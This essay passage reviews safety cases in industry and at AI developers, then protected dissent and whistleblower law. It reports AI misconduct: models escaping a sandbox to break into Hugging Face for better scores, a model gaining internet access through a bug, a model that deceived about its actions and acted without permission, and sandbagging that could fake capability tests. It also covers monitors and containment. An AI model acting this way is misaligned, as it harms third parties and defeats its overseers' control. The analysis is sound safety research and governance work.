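A third argument that relies on the same assumption would lower the figure only to about 5.0 percent, however good it was in other respects. If the assumption were tested by cutting the mains supply, and the generator started and the engineer could then rely on it, the chance that both original arguments were wrong would fall to about 0.3 percent. A reviewer with limited time should therefore look first for assumptions that the arguments share. In the Nimrod's case, they shared the belief that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

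The 10 and 5 percent figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to defend. Some researchers have proposed methods for calculating how confident a reader should be in a whole safety case. Graydon and Holloway, of NASA, examined 12 of these methods, according to slides by Rushby (2017). Their paper, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reports little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents had usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. Arithmetic with invented figures helps show how much a shared assumption can matter, but an engineer should not put its result on the front page of a safety case.

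### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

In 2012 the Health Foundation, a British charity, published *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, which reviewed six industries to see what hospitals could learn from them. The review found that safety cases could encourage structured thinking about risk and make assumptions explicit. It also warned that they could become a paper exercise and that the wrong people might write them.

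In a journal version of the review, Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries had adopted the method because stating the reasoning seemed obviously better than leaving it unstated. An earlier review of British rules that require a similar document for hazardous chemical sites found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. Serious railway accidents declined after safety cases were introduced in 1994, but they had already been declining, and privatisation was changing the industry at the same time.

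Civil aviation is an awkward example for advocates of safety cases, because flying is extremely safe and regulators do not require a safety case to certify an airliner. Rushby, in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, writes that the standard for aircraft software seems to work, since no incidents had come from mistakes in implementing the software's requirements, but that nobody really knows why. The standard does not establish that the requirements themselves are safe. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software largely did what its designers had specified, and the specification was dangerous. Aviation's record shows that an industry can become very safe without safety cases, but aviation has had decades of similar aircraft and careful accident investigations to learn from, which an industry with a new kind of product lacks.

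NASA commissioned two further reviews, both of assurance cases, which include safety cases as well as arguments about other properties such as security. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases and surveyed the methods for evaluating them. Their *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017) identified seven claimed benefits, for example that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and make it clearer who is responsible for what. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the 2017 review a valuable start but point out that it relied entirely on published literature, which contained very little systematic research, and on interviews with people who were reporting on their own work.

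Habli and his co-authors at the University of York, a centre of safety-case research, conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. Their conclusion is more credible because it goes against their own interests. They add that weak evidence doesn't prove that safety cases fail, and that most other safety activities have the same problem.

Some of the difficulty would remain even with more research funding. As with the internal regulators at British nuclear sites, accidents are too rare and the requirement applies too widely for a simple comparison. The requirement also tends to follow a disaster, when companies are making many other changes. Companies usually keep their safety cases confidential, and few will pay to assess the same system twice by different methods. The term "safety case" also covers too many practices for a single answer. A safety case that designers use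 while choosing equipment may have little in common with one that a consultant writes after the equipment has arrived. In the car industry, Sujan and colleagues found that some safety cases were bulky files that did little more than meet the letter of the standard.

The quality of review also differs. A regulator needs enough specialists to challenge each case. The law professor Rena Steinzor has argued that the United States should not copy Britain's system for the oil and chemical industries because the American regulator lacks the resources. If she is right, the same rule could work in one country and produce only paperwork in another.

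Habli and colleagues recommend that researchers first spell out how a safety case is supposed to make a system safer, then look for each step in real projects. For example, an engineer writing an argument might notice a contradiction, and the designers might then change their minds about the system. Both events can be observed without waiting for an accident. Researchers should also test a rival explanation, such as that the work mainly takes money from more useful safety activities. For aircraft software, the York researchers suggest comparing a full safety case with a hazard log and with the existing standard, then counting safety incidents over five years. They suspect that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for familiar wheel brakes but would help with software that steers an aircraft along the ground without a pilot.

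Such a study would be expensive, and few companies would agree to it. A regulator could get part of the answer by introducing the requirement at different sites at different times, in random order. Before each site began, researchers would record the planned design and the current rate of smaller failures, such as gas leaks, which are much more common than explosions. They could then see which design changes came from problems the safety case's writers found themselves and which came only after an outside assessor objected. If nearly all the changes followed an objection, the regulator would do better to spend its money on more assessors than on longer safety cases.

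## Safety cases written by AI developers

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl, Jonas Schuett and colleagues, recommends that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Development includes designing, training and fine-tuning a model as well as adding safeguards, so a company might have to explain this long before it has a product to sell. An engineer writing a safety case for an oil platform can draw on decades of experience with pumps, valves and fires, but AI developers had nothing comparable when the paper was published. Buhl, Schuett and colleagues admitted that nobody was yet clear what a safety case for frontier AI would look like.

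The UK's AI Security Institute took up the idea the same year, and its researchers wrote sample arguments, including one that a model could not carry out serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind then wrote safety cases into their policies. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of companies' 2025 commitments, quotes Anthropic's promise to make an "affirmative case" that would identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

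### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Proving that a model has no such goals is very hard, so the researchers claimed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming.

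One branch of the argument is about what any scheming model would need. The DeepMind researchers said it would need stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, so that it could do damage without its overseers noticing. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, which means understanding what it is and what situation it is in. They supported this branch with published work and their own analysis of how harm could come about. The other branch is about Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. The researchers gave the model tasks that stood in for the two abilities, and argued from its results that it lacked at least one of them. In outline:

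- Causing severe harm covertly requires both stealth and situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks stealth, or situational awareness, or both.
- Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm covertly.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third, so a critic has to attack one of the branches.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings of six outside reviewers, who each worked about a day a week for three months, or four person-months in all. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification of the main claim at the start and an invitation to comment on a draft at the end. To counter the safety case authors' confirmation bias, they tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, an approach Nancy Leveson recommends.

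The reviewers praised the DeepMind researchers for being unusually open about the structure of their argument and some of its weak points. But the case did not define severe harm. Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide which incidents qualify. The reviewers needed a threshold they could apply, so they chose their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

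The missing definition matters most for the claim about stealth, which relies on a comparison with employees. The DeepMind researchers argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill to succeed. They labelled their evidence "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found no formal modelling or worked examples in the paper, and considered its short supporting paragraph an intuitive analogy.

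They then looked for severe harm that involved no concealment. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike got past ordinary controls, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a single faulty software installation also got past ordinary controls at the trading firm Knight Capital. The software sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

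A defender of the case could reply that both were accidents, and that a model causing such a failure on purpose would still have to hide its intention. Knight Capital's loss also falls well below the reviewers' threshold. But the claim about stealth is probably false if a $2 billion outage counts as severe, because a model may need little more than access to the right system and one inattentive employee to cause one. The claim is more plausible if only a catastrophe for humanity counts, but the case then leaves out much of the harm that Google presumably wants to prevent.

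For the other branch, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked an ability than if it had it. If a model without the ability fails the tests 95 percent of the time and a model with it fails 5 percent of the time, a reader who was undecided beforehand should be 95 percent confident after a failure that the ability is missing. But if the tests resemble real work so poorly that a capable model would fail half the time, the reader should be only about 66 percent confident (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50)).

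These figures are invented. Barrett and colleagues published none because they thought any numbers would be too subjective and some of the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

The safety case requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, so it could still hold if the tests were wrong about the other. However, a model that recognised the tests and failed them on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, could fake both results. Barrett and colleagues found no proof in the paper that this had not happened. Sandbagging in this way requires some situational awareness, one of the two abilities the tests were meant to rule out.

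The reviewers also could not tell exactly what system the case covered. It might have been the language model alone, or the model with tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The invented engineer's form had the same gap. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also needed an expiry date, because its argument relies on the model lacking the abilities behind stealth and awareness, and DeepMind is working to increase some of them to make its products more useful. Barrett and colleagues wanted the case to state what behaviour would invalidate it.

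Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not establish whether anyone had used it when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or whether DeepMind meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind was just trying out a method.

The review also has weaknesses. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, the method they used, so their favourable account of it is not independent. They completed only one round of criticism, with no revised case in response, and even that took three months, nearly as long as the roughly 110 days between major new models. A developer that wanted a review like this before each release would need to involve the reviewers much earlier.

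### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has given its outside reviewers much more to look at. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it produces a risk report every three to six months. Each report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, covers facts about the models, how they could cause harm, evidence, safeguards, an analysis of the remaining risk and a review of past decisions. This is close to a safety case for the whole company. However, Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time, and it promised only to work towards making outside review a regular practice.

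METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. It takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. In October 2026, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarised one review by saying that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. A reviewer can reasonably believe a conclusion and doubt the argument for it. But if Anthropic uses the same method in its next report, when the models are stronger, the conclusion may be wrong and the method may not reveal the error.

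METR published a larger investigation on November 5. Its researchers had spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models and let them interview Anthropic researchers. They also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report.

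They estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the strongest internal model said they thought it made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of progress that has only roughly doubled.

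METR's main dispute with the August report was about this acceleration. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Faster development shortens the time a safety argument remains valid. At twice the old rate, a report meant to hold for six months has to allow for what used to be a year's progress.

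Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. Anthropic removed parts of METR's report before publication, including, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR said the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a real conflict, and it leaves the public relying on METR's word, which is still better than relying only on the company's.

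Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whose colleagues carried out the investigation, thought its findings meant that Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. He did not announce a change to any training run or release in his reply.

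### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI adopted safety cases after an accident, as Britain's offshore oil industry had. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that the company had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks to measure what they could do. OpenAI ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted software. They found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information that would improve their scores.

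Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to reports that the models had gone "rogue". In her view, people were mistaking the effects of a badly designed reward on a task OpenAI had set for autonomy, and few of them understood the limits of sandboxes. Either way, OpenAI had relied on a sandbox that failed to contain the models.

In August OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for succeeding. The two-week pause covered the latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to train the model.

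On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed a general rule requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

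In the documentation, the team must explain how it stops training from rewarding bad behaviour, for example by finding and repairing tasks on which a model can score well by cheating. It must also explain how the sandbox and the computers around it will contain the model, and how monitors will catch whatever gets through. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they do not cover how OpenAI's staff or customers use a finished model.

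*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes in more detail who reviews the safety case. A colleague writes a dissent that identifies flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the training run. One senior leader is personally accountable for the case, and OpenAI considers this in that leader's performance review. If someone later finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

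Requiring the training team to answer an assigned critic in writing might have made a difference before July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had raised concerns with top executives months earlier, and that executives told them the tests had to move quickly to keep the releases on time. An assigned critic may be less persuasive than those two employees, but the team would at least have had to respond.

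The vetoes are stronger than any power OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has, but all the named holders are executives of the company that wants the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi), Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power is not limited to one level of management. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them. But he distrusts safety arguments that work through a list of known risks, and does not believe this one would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system.

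In November OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, even though this slows releases. It also described the containment measures that a safety case would have to justify. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape, so that it can find the gaps first. These escape attempts are a more demanding test than a checklist of network settings, but they can reveal only the gaps that those models are able and willing to exploit.

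Outsiders cannot yet judge how good the cases are. Under the September guidelines, internal overseers such as the board's safety committee can read them, and auditors get enough access to check them. The public is to receive the findings of investigations after serious incidents, but the guidelines, as reported, include no promise to publish the cases. Jasmine Wang, who says in a letter with two colleagues that she co-led the safety case program, was one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed at about the time the guidelines appeared. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni ask the company to keep its promise to give outside evaluators lasting access.

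OpenAI would like the whole industry to accept a similar burden. In a November 30 essay, described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it proposed requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. A shared rule would help with a problem OpenAI says it faced in September, when it paused training without knowing whether competitors were holding themselves to the same standard.

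### Whether developers have borrowed only the name

Specialists in traditional safety engineering doubt that AI developers are using the safety case method they claim to have adopted. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that advocates justify safety cases for AI by their long use in industries such as nuclear power. That history supports using them for AI only if AI researchers also adopt those industries' techniques, and Feakins and colleagues think researchers mostly have not.

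Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of safety cases in the AI literature, where researchers tend to write the argument after the model exists and base it on tests that found nothing wrong. Safety engineers start before there is anything to test. They list the hazards, change the design to reduce them, and keep the case up to date until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. Tests such as firing birds into it supply only part of the argument. An AI developer working this way might change a model's training data so that it learns less about biological weapons, then explain in the safety case why that was enough.

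They also find mistakes in how AI researchers build arguments. One published template attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is good enough. That explanation is the step that would have exposed the hospital generator's untested switch. Barrett and colleagues reached a similar view from the DeepMind case. They argued that tests of a finished model cannot justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm unless there is also evidence about how the company built it and how the organization works.

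The critique assumes that established practice is worth copying, though Habli himself has called the evidence for it weak. A developer could also object that it cannot design a model's abilities the way an engineer designs a turbine blade, because many emerge in training and nobody knows about them until someone tests for them. This is a good reason to rely more on testing than aircraft makers do, but it doesn't excuse waiting until training is over, since a company can test a model and change course during training. OpenAI's September guidelines, which came after the critique, partly address it by requiring a safety argument before and during a training run.

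Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers have given the issue some attention. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss maintaining a safety case throughout a system's life, and other researchers say their approach could extend to decisions about training.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic objection. He thinks that writing safety cases makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing the kind of safety case AI researchers write, and that a proper one involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development. But the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case worked within an established tradition and still assumed their conclusion, so following that tradition does not fully answer Greenblatt's objection.

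### How to tell whether a case changed anything

A developer could test a safety case in the same way as a challenger, by comparing the plan it recorded beforehand with what it did. To link a change in the plan to the case, it would also have to log each reason for doubt, who raised it and when, and how the team responded. An auditor would need to see the dated drafts, because a team can easily rewrite its original plan to match the outcome.

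A developer may cancel a release because of bad test scores alone, without any written argument. In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without permission. The decision was costly and seems to have been a good one, but it does not by itself show that a safety case helped. A safety case would have contributed if its author had asked for one of those tests, or if a critic had pointed out that good scores elsewhere did not make up for the bad ones.

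An incident in training on September 20 suggests another way to check whether a safety case affects decisions. A model exploited a mistake in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In a similar incident under the new guidelines, the safety case would have helped if it listed the sealed network as an assumption and this led someone to halt other runs that depended on it, but not if staff halted the runs because of an alarm and corrected the document a week later.

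OpenAI could publish some of this without giving away secrets. Each year it could report how many runs needed a case, how many dissents led to a change before the run began, and how often someone used a veto. A year without vetoes could mean teams had fixed problems before the meeting or the reviewers had approved everything, and the number of dissents that led to changes would help distinguish the two.

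The test at Anthropic is whether the company accepts METR's estimate of the acceleration and then takes the steps its policy sets out for that threshold. DeepMind could clear up the question about Gemini 2.5 Pro more simply by saying whether the people who approved the model had read the safety case.

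## Whether protected dissent reaches the decision

OpenAI's training guidelines assign a colleague to argue against each safety case, but employees who object without being asked have to reach decision-makers on their own. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats about two employees who had warned executives before the Hugging Face break-in. The employees thought OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. As far as outsiders know, the executives did not have to answer them in writing or defend their answer to anyone else.

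Protected dissent is supposed to let such employees get a proper answer without losing their jobs. It takes three forms. In a formal disagreement procedure, an employee objects to a particular decision under their own name, and a manager has to respond. In a confidential reporting system, people describe mistakes and hazards to a neutral office, which removes their names before passing the information on. Whistleblower law protects people who report danger or wrongdoing to the authorities, and sometimes those who report it inside the company. Only the disagreement procedure is designed to bring an objection to the person making the decision.

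### Disagreements that someone must answer

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has two procedures for disagreements among its staff. One, called non-concurrence, applies before the NRC issues a document such as a safety evaluation. Managers ask the specialists involved to agree to the document. An engineer who refuses can explain why in writing, and the responsible manager must reply in writing before signing it.

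Once the NRC has adopted a position, an engineer who thinks it is wrong can file a differing professional opinion. Under Management Directive 10.159, a panel of three examines the objection, and the engineer can propose names for one seat. The panel and the engineer agree on a statement of the issue, and the panel then studies the evidence and makes a recommendation. The head of the relevant office decides. An engineer who loses can appeal, usually to the agency's most senior career official, and can ask the NRC to publish the file.

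In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the senior NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed one of these opinions. Geologists had found new faults near the plant, and Peck argued that it should shut down until its owner showed that vital equipment would survive an earthquake on them. The NRC concluded that earlier studies of a larger fault nearby covered the new ones, and it rejected his appeal in September 2014.

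Peck got a panel, a written answer and an appeal, which is more than OpenAI's two employees seem to have had. The agency may have been right about the faults, so his defeat does not mean that the procedure failed. But the case took more than a year while the plant kept running, and a company that plans to release a model next month would need a much faster process. The head of the office whose position is in dispute also usually makes the first ruling.

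NRC staff have sometimes gone around these procedures. In 2016 seven of the agency's electrical engineers petitioned it as private citizens to make other plants fix a weakness found at the Byron plant in Illinois or shut down. In 2012 a fault in one of the wires bringing power to Byron had left safety equipment without a proper supply, and the plant's automatic systems did not detect the fault.

The NRC's *Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect for Raising Mission-Related Concerns and Differing Views* (2018) found that some staff who disagreed believed they had suffered for it, and that fear of the same treatment discouraged others from speaking up. A colleague deciding whether to file an objection will mostly go by what happened to the last person who did, or by what people think happened. A belief that someone was punished can therefore discourage objections even if it is mistaken, as it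 may be when that person simply lost the argument.

At NASA, an employee who loses a technical argument can accept the decision, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. If they file one, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They take this account to the next level of management and to the technical authorities. Whoever decides must tell the dissenter the outcome, and the dissenter can appeal step by step to the administrator. Because the objectors help write the account, their doubts cannot be lost in a manager's summary, as happened before the Columbia accident.

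The procedure does not guarantee that people will treat an objector well. In June 2024 several thrusters failed as Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing over whether the crew should come home in it. NASA's report on the flight, released in February 2026, described heated and unprofessional arguments, and some staff felt that managers had dismissed their dissent. NASA still chose the cautious option and brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned months later in another company's capsule. The objections seem to have influenced the decision even though some of the objectors were treated badly, and those people may be slower to speak next time.

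### Reports to a neutral office

On December 1, 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood what an air traffic controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

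The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report their mistakes. Many were unwilling to do so because the FAA could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. NASA had the expertise to understand the reports and no power to punish anyone.

A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude sends NASA a form. A strip at the top has the pilot's name and telephone number, in case an analyst has questions. NASA then removes the strip, date-stamps it and returns it to the pilot, so NASA no longer has a record of who wrote the report. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, add the anonymous account to a public database and report urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them.

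The date stamp gives the pilot limited immunity. If the FAA discovers the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence. To qualify, the pilot must have reported within ten days, must not have broken the rule deliberately, and must have had no violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

The system receives about 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people will describe their own errors if they trust the recipient and get something in return. The count doesn't measure how often errors happen, because a pilot who fears punishment has more reason to report than one whose mistake nobody noticed. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert.

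Such a system would suit some problems at AI developers. An engineer who had skipped a check during a test, or had seen an agent get around a monitor, could report it to a neutral office, which could warn other companies with similar monitors. The system would work less well for a dispute over a particular release, because perhaps five people know enough to object to the release, and removing the name from a report would do little to hide who wrote it.

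### Going outside the organization

The third device is for employees who think their organization won't listen or who have already tried to be heard. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large U.S. companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, auditors 10 percent, and the main financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, 7 percent.

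In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties changed significantly after speaking up. Most of the cases predate the protection that Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, so conditions may have improved.

Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. People who reveal fraud against the U.S. government can receive a share of the money it recovers. These rewards are most common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health-care frauds but only 14 percent of those in industries where such rewards were unlikely. A reward can compensate for a ruined career, while a ban on retaliation can at best restore an employee's previous position. People who warn that an AI model is dangerous usually haven't uncovered stolen money,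 so there is no recovered money to share with them.

The study also included only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many employees knew about one and kept quiet.

### Counting reports and judging decisions

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, uses records from the largest provider of internal whistleblower hotlines. It found that companies whose hotlines received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in government fines and settlements. A substantial increase in reports (one standard deviation) was associated with about 7 percent fewer lawsuits and about 20 percent less in settlements over three years.

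Few reports might therefore be a reason for managers to worry. But the hotlines may not have caused the difference, since a company whose managers respond well to bad news will probably get more reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. Many of the reports also concern how bosses treat their staff, and a hotline that works for harassment may be of little use to an engineer who thinks a test was badly designed.

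A company can have a hotline and an open-door policy and still hear few of its employees' concerns. James Detert and Amy Edmondson interviewed about 200 people at a large technology company with several formal channels for raising concerns for *Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak* (2007). About half thought it was unsafe to speak up, and many withheld suggestions as well as complaints. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 people from a range of businesses for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 percent remembered feeling unable to raise something important with a boss at least once. Both samples came from particular companies and professions, but the findings make a lack of reports poor evidence that employees have no concerns.

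A company can also receive many objections and act on the wrong ones. Suppose that employees of the invented AI developer file 40 safety objections in a year, and 10 of them are right. The company acts on 10, and its annual report would show 40 objections and 10 changes whichever 10 it chose. If 8 of those it acted on were right, the procedure is working well. If only 2 were, the company is doing no better than if it had picked 10 at random, which would include 2.5 right ones on average.

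To tell these apart, the company could wait a year and then give the original objections to outside experts who do not know what it decided. The experts would judge whether each objection was sound, given the evidence available when it was raised. The NRC could do this now because it has decades of written disagreements on file.

### What AI employees asked for

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI without signing a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on these agreements.

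The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because it mostly covers illegal conduct, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism of their risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted employees to be able to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. If that failed, they wanted employees to be free to warn the public, even if some confidential information came out. The signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, but did not say how to separate a secret from a warning about it.

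Companies have made some progress on policies that protect dissent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), based on evidence collected by June 3, grades nine companies on governance, and three of the four indicators in that category are about whistleblowing. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus, while xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai failed. The institute recommended that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai each set up and publicise a whistleblower policy.

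Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but the institute thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company and by suppressing dissent in other ways. OpenAI had been the only company to publish its full policy when the institute looked a year earlier. Despite its published policy and respectable grade, OpenAI had a serious dispute over dissent four months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

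### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem (FindLaw, 2026). They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

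The largest developers must also have an anonymous internal channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must also show the reports and its responses to officers and directors, except that those accused in a report do not see it. These rules come close to a duty to answer, but the company can satisfy the monthly requirement by writing that it is still investigating, and nothing stops a release in the meantime.

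SB 53 also changes who has to prove what in court. An employee must first show that reporting the danger probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee for legitimate reasons anyway. This helps employees in the common cases where a manager had two motives or only the company has records of the motive.

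The coverage is narrow. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

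The invented engineer's test was meant to show whether a model could help a person break into a computer network. The engineer probably counts as a covered employee, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the list leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs, however large. If the company's published safety framework promised a realistic test, the engineer could instead report that the company had broken its promise. A large developer that breaks such a promise violates SB 53, and California law protects any employee who reports a violation to the authorities. The engineer would need a lawyer to work out which report the law protects.

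LawAI, a legal research organization, also points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone with an honest hunch may therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company identifies them and retaliates. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, although a court can also award damages.

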